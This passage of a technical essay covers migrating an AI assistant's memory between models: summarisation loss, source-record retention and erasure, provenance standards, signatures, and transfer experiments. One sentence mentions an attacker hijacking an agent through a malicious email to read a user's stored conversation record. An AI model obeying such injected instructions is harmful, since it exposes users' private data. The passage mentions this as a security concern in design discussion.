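The value 0.95 is illustrative, and the true figure depends heavily on how much the model has to cut. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two versions, one with the qualification in brackets and one with it in labelled fields for source and certainty. A model then compressed each claim, together with seven other notes, into a total of 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 14.4% of the bracketed qualifications and 30.3% of the labelled ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 40.8% and 56.1%. These limits were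 so tight that the models sometimes dropped the whole claim. In an earlier version of the test, the model had ample room to shorten a single sentence and lost nothing.

The probability can also change when the model does. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe memory as a chain,

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ; θ),

where Mₜ is the memory at session t, Hₜ is that session's dialogue, U is the procedure that writes the new memory, and θ stands for its settings, including the model. They replaced the model partway through some runs and compared them with runs that kept the old one. The new model lost facts that its predecessor had preserved, whereas stores that the agent searched were almost unaffected.

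A developer who still has the source record can avoid this chain of rewrites by writing each new version of the notes from the conversations instead of from the previous notes. Every version is then one rewrite away from the source. Under the same assumption, each version would keep 95% of the source's qualifications and could restore one that an earlier model had dropped.

### Exact evidence, approximate index

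Archivists can avoid chains of conversions by keeping each file in its original format and converting a copy only when a reader asks for it. *Digital preservation strategies* calls this migration on request. Every conversion starts from the original, and a file that nobody requests needs no conversion. However, the archive has to keep its conversion tools working, and readers may have to wait.

*MIGRO* applies much the same idea to agent memory. The system keeps what the user and others said, with the speaker, time and order, without summarising it. It builds an approximate index for finding passages and chooses what to show the model only when a question arrives. A summary could permanently erase a distinction that a later reader needs, but a passage that the system leaves out of one answer is still available for the next question.

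The index can be approximate because it only has to find the right passages. Each passage has a vector, which the system compresses to save space, and this moves the vector slightly. Let ε be the furthest that any vector moves. For a query vector of length one, each passage's similarity score changes by at most ε. If a search returns the K best passages, the compression cannot alter that set as long as

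s(K) − s(K+1) > 2ε,

where s(K) is the original score of the passage in place K. Passage K can lose at most ε and passage K+1 can gain at most ε, so they cannot change places. When their scores are closer than that, the search may return a different passage, but it has not damaged either of them.

"Exact" recovery here means recovering the text as it was saved, as a sequence of token numbers. The system normalises the text before saving it, so a developer who may need the messages precisely as they arrived has to store them separately.

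The system also compresses its archive, and accepts a compressed version only after restoring it in full and comparing it with the saved state, as CAMiLEON called for. But the compression relies on a language model's next-token predictions, so a future developer would need the same predictor to unpack the archive. For a set of ten conversations, compression reduced the archive from 2.38 to 0.87 megabytes. An archivist would probably keep an uncompressed copy instead, since it takes only about 1.5 megabytes more.

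*MIGRO* tested transfers by building a memory store with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and passing the store to other models. The scores below are for LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, on which Qwen3-4B scored 54.13 out of 100.

| Receiving model | With the inherited store | With a store rebuilt from the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.52 | 55.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.37 | 60.32 |
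| Qwen3-32B | 62.33 | 61.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.48 | 45.19 |
| Phi | 49.73 | 49.65 |

The inherited store was about as useful as a new one in every case. Mistral 7B scored well below the original model, but it did no better with a store of its own, so the transfer was not the cause. On another path, the same store went from Qwen3-4B to Ministral 14B, which scored 57.41 with it, and then to Gemma 26B, which scored 66.28. With Mem0's extracted notes, those two receiving models scored 47.55 and 56.83. The store also kept working as it grew. A receiving model that added its own observations after the handover scored 45.13, compared with 45.19 for a complete rebuild.

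These scores measure question answering, so they do not show whether an agent respects a prohibition that nobody asks about. The system also passes evidence to a model as vectors. Developers generally cannot do this with commercial models accessed over the internet and would have to send text instead.

Keeping every statement leaves the reader to work out how the statements fit together. On histories of a million tokens, the system scored 79.64 for following preferences but only 39.64 for resolving contradictions and 37.44 for putting events in order. If a user has changed her mind three times, the agent therefore still needs a note of her latest decision, even if it has all three conversations.

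### What it costs to keep everything

Storage is the smallest of the costs, at least for text. *MIGRO* needed an average of 1.86 megabytes for a million-token history, compared with 125.5 for Mem0. Including the components that all users share raises *MIGRO*'s average to 4.83 megabytes per user with 100 users and 2.15 with 1,000, not counting the model that does the compression. Images and recordings take far more space. Rereading the record also costs more than storing it, since a developer pays for every token that an auditing model reads.

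Privacy is a more serious drawback of keeping the original record. The record includes details that good notes would leave out, such as an argument with a sister or a password pasted by mistake. It also contains statements about people who never agreed to talk to the assistant. Moving to a new model can spread this material further, because a company that uses an outside provider's model to rebuild its notes has to send that provider the conversations. *Digital preservation strategies* similarly warns that online conversion tools may be unsuitable for collections closed to the public.

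A complete record is also a better target for a thief than a page of notes, because anyone who copies it gets years of someone's correspondence in searchable form. If the agent can search the record during ordinary work, an attacker who takes control of the agent through a malicious email may be able to read that record.

Erasure conflicts most directly with the archival rule. European data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data and, in many cases, gives people a right to have it erased. Suppose a user asks her assistant to forget a former colleague. The developer has to remove the passages about him and every note that drew on them. A search for his name would miss some of those notes, such as "Finds her team stressful", which may be based entirely on what she said about him. Index entries may also encode what she said, and the developer cannot reach copies that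 she exported to another assistant.

Keeping the source record helps the developer correct notes after passages are erased. If each note points to the passages behind it, the developer can find the notes that used the erased passages and rewrite them from what remains. If the record is already gone, nobody can tell which notes depended on those passages.

Backups also complicate erasure requests. *Digital preservation strategies* advises archives to keep several copies, including some off site, so that no accident can destroy the last one, but an erasure request requires the company to destroy them all. One remedy is to encrypt each conversation with its own key and destroy the key on request, which makes every backup of that conversation unreadable at once. The company still has to deal with the notes separately, because they repeat the content in other words.

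### A retention rule

Permanent retention suits a national archive better than a personal assistant. A workable rule for agent memory keeps everything through the period when it is most useful and then keeps less:

1. Keep the whole source record, read-only, until the next migration is over and someone has checked the new memory against it.
2. After that, keep the principal's exact words for every permission and prohibition, and the passages on which current entries rest. Delete everything else on a date the principal knows in advance.
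3. Write new notes from the source record, in batches. Add or withdraw entries instead of rewording old ones.
4. Let an erasure request override the other rules, and apply it to notes, indexes and backups as well as conversations.

The developer has to keep the full record through a migration because an auditor looking for omissions needs the passages that no entry cites. When trimming the record, the developer should keep the date and speaker of each remaining passage, and enough of the surrounding exchange for it to make sense. Otherwise a cited passage can make a false entry look accurate, as happened with Tim's violin lessons.

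Trimming the record permanently removes any instruction that both models and the auditor missed. A principal who prefers the privacy risk to that loss could keep the full record longer. Someone who discusses patients or clients with an assistant might want the record deleted well before the next migration. In that case, the developer should do the audit early, before the conversations expire.

The third rule follows Heslop and colleagues' proposal that the Australian archive convert each record only once. The agent can still update its memory as events unfold. When the trip to Singapore is over and the user has confirmed that she went, the agent adds a dated entry and removes the old one from its working notes.

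Between migrations, the agent should not search the source record in ordinary work. The developer can open it for an audit, a dispute or a rebuild, and the principal should be able to read it whenever she likes. Similarly, the Australian archive planned to let researchers have a copy of the original file along with the converted one, but did not promise that they could open the original. A user would have no such trouble opening her old conversations.

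### When the source record is gone

Many developers will find that the conversations no longer exist. The next best evidence is the earliest surviving version of the notes, perhaps in a backup or an old export, because it has been rewritten the fewest times. The developer should keep a read-only copy of that version along with the current one, since the early version will lack recent facts and the current one may have lost old caveats. Sent emails, calendar entries and files may confirm some of what the notes contain, but another set of notes that a model wrote from the same store does not count as confirmation.

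Entries that cannot be confirmed should move in their existing words, with a label showing that their source is missing. Asking the new model to tidy them would add another rewrite, and the model cannot identify which words were the principal's own. Kwon found that even a correct repair may not last. In a small trial, a model restored missing qualifications to eight notes, four as bracketed phrases and four as labelled lines. The next compression removed all four bracketed phrases but only one of the labelled lines. If the principal supplies a missing qualification, the developer should store it in a separate field.

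The agent should keep obeying a prohibition she hasn't confirmed, because obeying it unnecessarily usually does little harm, but it should not act on a permission until she confirms it. This will mean some extra questions in the first weeks, and the developer can start with the entries about actions that affect other people or cannot be undone.

In the invented example, model B would have to ask the user what "values discretion" refers to before drafting anything for her team. Her answer would be a new source record, dated the day she gave it. It would be good evidence of what she wants now, though not of what she once told model A.

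## Recording where each memory came from

The user's answer to model B stays useful only while the memory store records that she gave it and when. If a later model shortens the answer to another two-word note, nobody will be able to tell it from a guess. Archivists avoid this confusion by documenting provenance, the history of each record.

### Provenance and custody in archives

Archives group records by the person or office that created them instead of by subject, a rule that French archivists set out in the nineteenth century as *respect des fonds*. A document's origin affects its meaning. A list of staff to dismiss may be a decision if it comes from the director's files, but only a suggestion if it comes from a consultant's. Memory systems often group entries by topic, which can put a hotel the user chose next to one the assistant only proposed.

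An archive also documents the chain of custody, the sequence of people and institutions that have held a record. Each of them could have altered it, so if there is a gap in the chain, nobody can later rule out a change made during that time. Archivists also document every deliberate change to a record, as OAIS advises for transformations, so that anyone who later finds something odd in the file can trace it to the change that caused it.

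### PREMIS and PROV

Two standards give this history a fixed form. PREMIS, which the Library of Congress maintains for digital archives, describes objects, events, agents and rights. An event is anything that happens to an object, such as a virus check or a format conversion, and each event has a date and an outcome. PROV, a more general standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes activities that use existing entities and generate new ones. A derivation links each new entity to what it came from.

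| In the example | PREMIS | PROV |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message and model A's entry | Objects | Entities |
| Writing the entry, and later upgrading the model | Events | Activities |
| The user, model A and the company | Agents | Agents |
| The entry's origin in her message | A relationship between objects | Derivation |
| What the assistant may do with the entry | Rights | No core equivalent |

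In both standards, an "agent" is any person, organisation or program that played a part in what happened, so the term covers much more than AI agents.

In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues point out that a derivation shows where content came from, but not whether the transformation was correct. They add two relations, support and contradiction, which PROV lacks because it describes how things were made and does not compare their contents. Model A's entry derives from the user's message, but the message does not support "is leaving". A record containing only derivations would make the entry look better supported than it is.

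### A full record for the example

According to the survey, each memory entry should include the type of source, the time, the author, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced the entry, a confidence level and an update history. The table below applies this list to the invented example and adds the prompt and the migration. It gives the entry's status in words instead of a confidence score, because two models may use the same score differently. The example continues after the upgrade, when the user objects to the handover plan and the company corrects the entry.

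| Field | Value | How the system knows |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, version 1 | "User is leaving her firm; values discretion." | Software log |
| Source passage | "I'm thinking of leaving the firm next year; don't mention it in drafts for colleagues." | Model A cited the message; software copied it |
| Speaker and date | The user, 12 March 2026 | Software log |
| Writer | Model A, release 4.1 | Software log |
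| Prompt | Memory-writing prompt, version 7 | Software log |
| Operation | Summary of one message | Software log |
| Status when written | Stated | Model A's own label |
| Migration | 3 November 2026: model B replaced model A as reader; text unchanged, checksum matched | Software log |
| Status after review | "Is leaving": unsupported. "Values discretion": inferred | An auditor's judgement, 20 November 2026 |
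| Later edit | 20 November 2026: version 2 restored the user's words and kept version 1 as history | Software log |
| Restriction | Not for drafts to colleagues | The auditor, from the source passage |

The last column follows a distinction in the survey. Software can log some facts as they happen, a person or model can judge others afterwards, and the agent reports some about itself. Wang and colleagues consider self-reports the weakest of the three. In this record, the dates and version numbers are dependable, but the label for whether the user stated the claim, which matters most for model B, is initially only model A's self-report. A system should therefore store who assigned the label along with the label.

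The writer and prompt fields are useful to the company, even though model B doesn't need them. If an auditor finds that version 7 of the prompt tends to turn plans into facts, the company can search for every entry produced with that version and check those first. Without these fields, it would have to check the whole store.

### How an import turns a guess into a fact

Suppose nobody had corrected the entry and the user had moved to another company's assistant in November. The old assistant exports the text of its memory without the other fields, and she pastes that text into the new one. The new system logs it as a message from the user, dated that day, containing the words "User is leaving her firm". Its memory writer then extracts an entry and may label it as something the user stated in November 2026.

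Each step is accurate by itself. The words did arrive in a message from the user on that date, and an auditor who followed the new entry to its source would find them there. But model A wrote them eight months earlier, and the import makes them look like a recent statement by the user, which would be stronger evidence.

In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the general fault "provenance-role collapse". It occurs when a system merges statements that have different origins or roles, or treats several mentions of one thing as separate things. In their example, an assistant asked how many screenplays Joanna has written may count the same screenplay again each time she mentions it.

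The new system can avoid the false attribution by logging the paste as an import event, with the previous assistant as the author of every claim in it. If the original date is missing, the system should record it as unknown. If the import format has no room for these fields, the old assistant can put them in the text: "On 12 March 2026 the assistant inferred that the user may leave her firm." That sentence survives copying and pasting, although the next writer could still shorten it.

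### What current systems record

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares its memory system with ten others. Seven of the ten differ from one another in how they treat an entry's history.

| System | What it records | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | An update replaces the old value and its history |
| Memobase | Profile fields and a list of events | It deletes messages after processing them, and updates overwrite fields |
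| Mastra | A dated log of observations | Rewriting the log removes old observations and the trail to their sources |
| Supermemory | The source passage, and links between versions | A model infers the links, so one wrong link corrupts the version history |
| Hindsight | Links from facts to sources | Merging keeps the newest belief without a record of earlier ones |
| Zep | Links to source episodes | Contradicted facts remain, marked as no longer valid |
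| ByteRover | The origin of each entry and a reason for each change | The history remains, but keeping it may cost too much at high volume |

The comparison comes from the developers of a competing product, and these systems change quickly. In *Eywa*, Joshi (2026) also compares rivals with his own system, and lists Mem0's handling of provenance as not publicly specified. A developer planning a migration should therefore test the store directly by changing a fact and checking whether the old value and its source remain.

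The survey's findings are consistent with Zhu and Wu's. None of the memory systems it reviewed fully handled conflicting entries or checked entries against evidence. Security systems that monitor an agent from outside did this best. They track how a memory influences the current run but do not keep the memory's own history, so the tracking information is lost before the next session and is unavailable for a migration, which takes place between sessions.

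### Links back to the source

Agent Zero attaches a record to every item x in its memory:

π(x) = ⟨o(x), t(x), ev(x)⟩.

Here o(x) is the item's origin, such as dialogue, a document or inference, t(x) is the time it was created, and ev(x) is a pointer to the evidence. These fields would distinguish a guess from a quotation, but the definition has no field for the model that wrote the item or the prompt it was given. When answering, the system may cite only items it has opened, and it must decline to answer if they do not support every claim. Zhu and Wu conclude that the design rules out fabrication. Software can enforce the rule about opened items, but someone or something still has to judge whether an item supports a claim. An answer could also cite model A's entry correctly and repeat a mistake in it.

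Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Through Change*, prove a more limited property of their system, MHG-Mem, which stores text and images. It keeps a history z for each attribute that changes, such as the price of a backpack. Every state in the history cites a fact f, and ρ(f) identifies the round of conversation that the fact came from. If the history cites facts f₁ to fₘ, its sources are

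Src(z) = {ρ(f₁), …, ρ(fₘ)}.

The proposition holds if each of those rounds is still in the archive and the link from z leads to exactly the facts that its states cite. Following the link then returns f₁ to fₘ, and applying ρ to them gives exactly Src(z). The proposition still holds after new facts are added or a history is replaced, provided that the replacement's references are valid.

Tang and colleagues note that the property does not require the system to extract facts correctly or write true summaries. MHG-Mem could wrongly store "is leaving", link it to the user's message and still satisfy the proposition. The property guarantees that an auditor could find the message and see the mistake. That guarantee fails if someone deletes the message or moves the notes to a new system without the archive.

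These links also improved answers. With Qwen3.8-27B, adding links from histories to facts raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.7 to 73.3. Removing the tool that opens the original conversation and images lowered the average to 69.8, so the originals contained details that the notes lacked.

### Checking support at the time of writing

Eywa saves each of the user's messages before a model derives anything from it. It then tests each fact the model proposes against the saved text. The fact must share enough wording with its source, keep any dates, amounts and quotations exactly, be about a person the source mentions, and preserve negation and uncertainty. In an audit of 132 proposed facts, these tests rejected 11, mostly because the wording overlapped too little or the model had invented a value.

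In the invented example, the tests would probably reject "values discretion" because it shares no words with what the user said. "User is leaving her firm" overlaps well with her message, so only the uncertainty test could reject it, and only if the system recognised "thinking of" as uncertain. If the system rejected both facts, her message would still be in the store, but the working notes would contain nothing about her instruction. So when a fact is rejected, there is reason to go back to the message and write a better fact.

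Jin and colleagues built MemIR, a system that keeps verbatim passages, search cues (such as names and dates), and claims separate. Only claims can serve as facts in an answer, and each must cite at least one stored passage. This rule excludes claims with no source, but it would not exclude model A's entry, because that entry is based on a real passage.

On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about long conversations, MemIR scored 48.3 and the next best system scored 40.7. MemIR did less well on LoCoMo questions that require combining several facts, where a model acting as judge scored its answers at 70.2 and the best system's at 74.8. Jin and colleagues attribute the lower score to the answering model, which still has to reason across the claims it receives.

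### Recording later changes

A provenance record also has to show why an entry changed. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a client's budget of $30,000. A message raises it to $50,000, and a week later the user retracts the increase as an error. A system that overwrote the old figure can't restore it, and one that only keeps old messages has the figure but no record that $50,000 replaced it. The paper's system stores that relation, so a retraction brings back the previous value. In the paper's tests, it recovered from every such error, while a system that overwrites recovered from none.

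Their system also labels a replaced value as superseded if it was right until something changed, or contradicted if it was wrong from the start. If the user decides in the autumn to stay at her firm, "thinking of leaving" becomes superseded, but "is leaving" should be labeled contradicted because it was never true. An agent needs this distinction when it has to explain an old draft to her.

Keeping this history reduced the share of out-of-date answers to questions about changed facts from 19.4% to 10.9%. Overall accuracy was 52.6%, about the same as the best retrieval system's 50.8%.

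This design treats the order in which statements arrive as the order of events, so a migration could introduce errors. An old memory imported in November could replace a correction the user made in October. To prevent this, the import has to include the original dates, and the system has to order memories by them.

### When provenance helps a search

Provenance can also help an agent find evidence for some questions. In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,000 questions about synthetic logs of agents operating computers. A search succeeded only if it returned, within 2,048 tokens, every passage marked as evidence.

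| What the system searched | Success |
|---|---|
| The whole log, cut into windows of fixed length | 53.6% |
| Only the inputs and outputs of tools, cut the same way | 58.8% |
| The same text, with no piece running across two fields | 72.8% |
| The same pieces, with links showing which event fed which | 78.4% |

Respecting the boundaries of the original record produced the largest gain. Searching only tool text produced a smaller one, and part of that gain arose because the test's questions drew their evidence only from tool text.

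Links between events helped most on questions that needed several facts from different events, raising success by 12.8 points. On questions about a single fact, the gain was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Randomly rewiring the links removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on which events were linked. When there was room for only 256 tokens, the links slightly reduced the amount of evidence found. In a small follow-up on answers, the same pieces scored 77.8% with links and 75.6% without them, which was not a reliable difference.

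This study used computer logs rather than conversations, so its percentages may not carry over to personal memory, but the pattern is plausible there too. Answering "When did I mention leaving?" requires one passage, while answering "Have I changed my mind about leaving?" requires at least two and their order. Saving each message separately, with its speaker and date, is an easy way to get the larger benefit found in this study.

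### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces the same one. If an entry's hash matches one recorded earlier, the text has not been changed, either by accident or deliberately, provided that nobody could have replaced the earlier hash too. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed exactly that text. If the holder is the company's memory service, the signature does not establish which model wrote the entry.

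Neither method can show that an entry is true or that its writer interpreted the source fairly. Model A's service could have signed "User is leaving her firm" when the entry was written, and the signature would still be valid after the migration. In a dispute, the signature would prove that model A made the mistake before the migration, but it wouldn't help a reader decide whether to believe the entry.

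A signature no longer matches once somebody changes the text. When a new model rewrites an entry, the new service has to sign the result, and the record has to point back to the signed original.

Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage* that a signature identifies an entry's writer but does not show what the entry drew on. Their defence records which earlier entries influenced each new one. If outside material is labelled untrusted, entries derived from it inherit the label as long as each link in the chain is strong enough. The signature protects the label from alteration, but the strength of a link is an estimate, which in one version comes from a second language model.

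Most agent systems do not yet protect their logs against later alteration. Wang and colleagues found no report of such protection in the tracing systems they surveyed, so trusting a log means trusting whoever holds it. For a commercial assistant, that is the company whose conduct may be in question. Giving the user a signed copy of the memory store before each migration would let them check the company's later account against it.

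### Costs

The record for the invented example is many times longer than the seven-word entry it describes, but entries can share much of this material, since thousands may point to one stored copy of the same prompt. As with the source record, reading takes more resources than storage. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement that Zep used more than 600,000 tokens to process one LoCoMo conversation, although it comes from Mem0's developers, who compete with Zep.

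Provenance also carries the privacy risks of the source record, since it repeats the user's exact words. Even a hash can reveal what a short entry contained, because someone can hash a guess and compare. Adding secret random text before hashing prevents this. Logs of agents' work may contain passwords and private file names, which is one reason researchers seldom get to study real ones.

Eywa allows a user's source messages to be deleted, whereas Qin and Lu's design keeps everything it has admitted. To honour a request for erasure, that design would need an exception that removes the content from old values as well as current ones.

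Recording sources is wasted effort if the new model never sees the labels or ignores them. Eywa normally gives the model reading the memory short facts and reserves the evidence for audits, which keeps answers fast but leaves that model unable to weigh a fact by its source. In Joshi's test, Qwen3 32B answered 79.7% of questions correctly from memory written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 69.1% from memory it had written itself. Claude's memory was clearly useful to Qwen, but the test did not examine whether Qwen would have used provenance.

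Structure alone does not make up for a weak model. With MemIR's format, GPT-4.1-mini scored 32.3 on questions about contradictions and MiMo-7B scored 12.4. Some of that gap may come from how well each model wrote the memory, so it does not measure only how well they read the labels.

A developer can rely less on how the model reading the memory interprets its provenance by keeping two versions of that provenance. The full record stays with the store for auditors, and the model receives a short label in ordinary words, such as "the user said this in March 2026" or "an earlier assistant inferred this". If a label restricts what the agent may do, software can enforce the restriction before the agent acts. In the example, if a draft addressed to the user's colleagues drew on the entry about her departure, the software could hold it back and ask her first, regardless of how model B had interpreted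 the label.

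## Choosing how to move the memory

After auditing a memory, keeping the source record and logging where each entry came from, a developer still has to decide how to move it. The quickest way is to hand over the store unchanged. The new model can also rebuild the memory from the source record, rewrite the old notes in its own words, or convert them to a fixed schema. Or the developer can keep the old model running, so that the same model continues to read the notes. A user who switches to another company's assistant seldom controls either system, and usually has to ask the old assistant to write out what it has stored.

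Goyal and Ray compared several of these routes by moving the same histories between two models in each of the four common forms of memory.

### The experiment

The test used 48 scripted synthetic histories in which random codes stood in for names and values. Models couldn't already know or guess the codes, so they could answer only from memory. Each history had 160 questions about direct facts, changes over time, contradictions, chains of several facts, and different names for the same thing. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the code exactly.

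Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote free-form notes and fixed-schema records for every history. Each then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other model's. For comparison, they also answered from the full transcripts and from searchable chunks.

The main measure is retained performance after swap (RPAS). When a memory moves from model A to model B, RPAS compares B's accuracy using A's memory with B's accuracy using a memory it wrote itself:

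RPAS(A → B) = (accuracy of B with A's memory − chance) / (accuracy of B with B's memory − chance).

An RPAS of 1 means the inherited memory is as useful to the new model as its own would be. Because the codes are random, the chance of guessing one correctly is practically zero, so the ratio of mean accuracies is a good approximation of RPAS. For Qwen reading Llama's notes, the ratio is 0.339/0.472, or about 0.72. For Llama reading Qwen's notes, it is 0.475/0.376, or about 1.26.

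| Memory | Reader | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's | RPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | 0.72 |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | 1.26 |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 1.00 |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | 1.00 |

Changing the writer of the schema records moved accuracy by an average of only 0.04 percentage points (±0.20). Both models answered more questions correctly from these records than from the full transcripts, on which Qwen scored 91% and Llama 71%. But Goyal and Ray had tailored the schema to the test, and few developers will know so exactly what their users will say.

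RPAS isolates the effect of the inherited memory by comparing the new model with itself, but a user would compare the new agent with the old one. An upgrade from Llama to Qwen would have lowered the agent's accuracy when answering from Llama's notes from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen was much better at reading transcripts. A switch from Qwen to Llama would have left accuracy almost unchanged, moving it from 47.2% to 47.5%.

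### Why the average hid the effect

Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions, each with a threshold of five percentage points. One was that retained performance, averaged over both directions, would fall by more than five points when a model inherited another model's notes. It instead rose by 1.47 points. A reader who saw only this average might conclude that notes move safely between models.

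The figure is small because Qwen's loss of about 28 points and Llama's gain of about 26 nearly cancel. Even its sign depends on how it is calculated. The mean accuracies in the table imply an average loss of 0.9 points, whereas Goyal and Ray calculated a ratio for each history and then averaged the ratios.

The average still indicates whether a model reads its own notes better than another model's. In plain accuracy, that advantage was about 1.7 points across the two models. Most of the difference in accuracy came from the quality of the notes. Both models answered about 47% of the questions correctly from Qwen's notes, but only 38% and 34% from Llama's. In a preliminary test with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence the questions required, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space.

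A developer will normally move memory in only one direction, and should test that direction. The result is also a reason not to rebuild notes automatically after every change of model. A company that switches to a cheaper model may do better to keep the notes the previous model wrote, as Llama did with Qwen's.

### Where the information went missing

To locate the losses, Goyal and Ray had each model answer under three conditions. It first used the memory normally, then received the relevant stored items, and finally received the original event. Improvement when the model was given the stored items suggests that its search had failed. Further improvement when it was given the original event suggests that something was lost when the model wrote the memory. They attributed the remaining errors to reading, although some questions may just have been hard.

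| Source of the loss | Notes | Searchable chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the store | 46.7 points (80%) | 0.5 points (1%) |
| Finding the right item | 3.6 points (6%) | 36.4 points (81%) |
| Reading it | 8.1 points (14%) | 8.1 points (18%) |
| Total shortfall from perfect accuracy | 58.4 points | 45.0 points |

About four-fifths of the notes' shortfall therefore arose before any migration, and the share was 88.8% when Qwen read Llama's notes. Chunks lost almost nothing in storage, but the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. When the models received the right chunk directly, their accuracy rose from 53–56% to 88–95%. The search was deliberately basic, with no keyword matching or second step to reorder the results, so a better one should miss less.

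These figures also explain why rewriting notes in the new model's style did not help. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes, and by 4.2 points when Llama rewrote Qwen's. Llama dropped exact codes in 46% of its rewrites, though the test was incomplete because it processed only 42% of the notes it was supposed to. In a personal memory, the details most like those codes are dates, names and amounts, so a rewrite might drop those too.

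### Replacing the search model

Goyal and Ray tested replacing an embedder, the component behind searches by meaning, with a newer version. With the old index, the models answered 42.6% of the questions. Converting every chunk with the new embedder raised this to 54.5%. Converting only half of them raised it to 47.5%, a nearly 60% smaller improvement.

A developer can avoid this loss by building the new index separately and switching to it only when it is complete. If the change has to be gradual, the system should keep the old and new vectors apart and search each set with the embedder that made it.

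### Repairing inherited notes

Goyal and Ray also measured what it took to repair a memory after a move. They counted a repair as successful if the new model reached at least 90% of the accuracy it had with a memory of its own.

| Repair | Llama's memory moved to Qwen | Qwen's memory moved to Llama | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes from the notes alone | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | None succeeded |
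| Rewrite the notes from the raw history | 34 of 48 | 0 of 48 | $0.76 |
| Convert all chunks with the new embedder | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild the schema records | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | About $0 |

The raw history helped only a model that could process it. Llama reached its output limit before finishing any reconstruction, so a higher limit might have improved the result. Llama had also scored higher with Qwen's unaltered notes than with its own, so its attempted repairs appear to have worsened a memory that was already good enough.

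The successes were modest too. Qwen answered 47.2% of the questions correctly from its own notes, so a memory that met the target of 90% of that accuracy could still answer only about 42%. Only 22 of the 48 histories reached 99% of Qwen's own accuracy. Rebuilding the memory can avoid the problem of inheriting poorly written notes, but the result is limited by how well the new model writes.

At the study's prices, rebuilding notes for 100,000 histories of this size would cost about $76,000, and converting their chunks for a new embedder would cost about $1,300. Before paying for a rebuild, a developer should check that the new model can finish processing one of the longest histories.

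### A 20-question check

Running all 160 questions takes time, so Goyal and Ray tested whether 20 fixed questions could predict accuracy on the other 140. The predictions were off by an average of 9.5 percentage points for histories not used in calibration, 10.0 for a new pair of models, and 12.0 for a new form of memory. For the new form of memory, the predictions were also too high by 3.1 points on average.

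Errors of this size are roughly what chance would produce. When a model gets about half of its answers right, its score has a standard error of about 11 points with 20 questions and 5 points with 100. A 20-question check could therefore easily miss a loss like Qwen's 13 points, or suggest one where none existed. Goyal and Ray recommend using it to rank possible migrations and stop obviously bad ones, with a full evaluation before approval. It would probably detect a broken search index, but it would detect a missing prohibition only if one of the 20 questions asked about it.

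### What random codes leave out

The experiment used facts that have one correct value. A code means the same to every model, so a model may fail to find it but is unlikely to misinterpret it. Much of a personal memory is more open to interpretation. If an entry records that a user "likes directness", one model may leave out greetings while another criticises her drafts more harshly. Neither reaction would have affected the scores, because the experiment tested only whether models could give the correct values. The 1.7-point advantage for models reading their own notes may therefore greatly underestimate the advantage when the notes describe someone's personality.

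The schema result is also hard to extend to such entries. A project's deadline fits into one field, but a user's preference may depend on the situation. For example, she may enjoy long explanations but get impatient with them when she is working to a deadline. If the schema offers only "preferred length: short or long", the writer has to choose one and leave out the condition. Two models might choose differently, or they might both choose "short" and produce a stable record that is wrong whenever she isn't working to a deadline.

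A fixed schema suits dates, amounts, permissions and lists of people who must not learn something. The developer should still fill it from the source record. Goyal and Ray built their records from the histories, and a schema filled from old notes would lack whatever the notes omitted.

The percentages probably don't apply directly to personal memory, because both models were small and every history fit in their context windows. The finding about omissions is more likely to apply, because a reader can't use a caveat that the writer left out, just as it can't use a missing code.

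### Keeping the old model

Keeping the old model is similar to emulation in an archive. In the experiment, Llama scored 3.7 points higher than Qwen when both used Llama's notes. An old model may therefore use its own notes slightly better than a more capable successor would, but this figure comes from only one pair of models.

Anyone can store an open-weight model and run it again later if suitable hardware and software still exist, but the provider of a commercial model decides whether that is possible. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had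 seen at other AI labs.

Preserved weights don't immediately help a developer who cannot run them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and developers receive at least 60 days' notice. The September 29, 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available through Anthropic's API until November 30, 2026. At that rate, a memory that a user builds over five years could outlast several models. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they offer, so a developer may have a little longer there.

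Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. It has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still use the model, and developers can request access. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

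The software around a model also changes. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a version of its developer interface without "temperature" and two related settings, which control how much a model's output varies. A developer who wants to reproduce an old agent exactly may need to keep using an earlier version.

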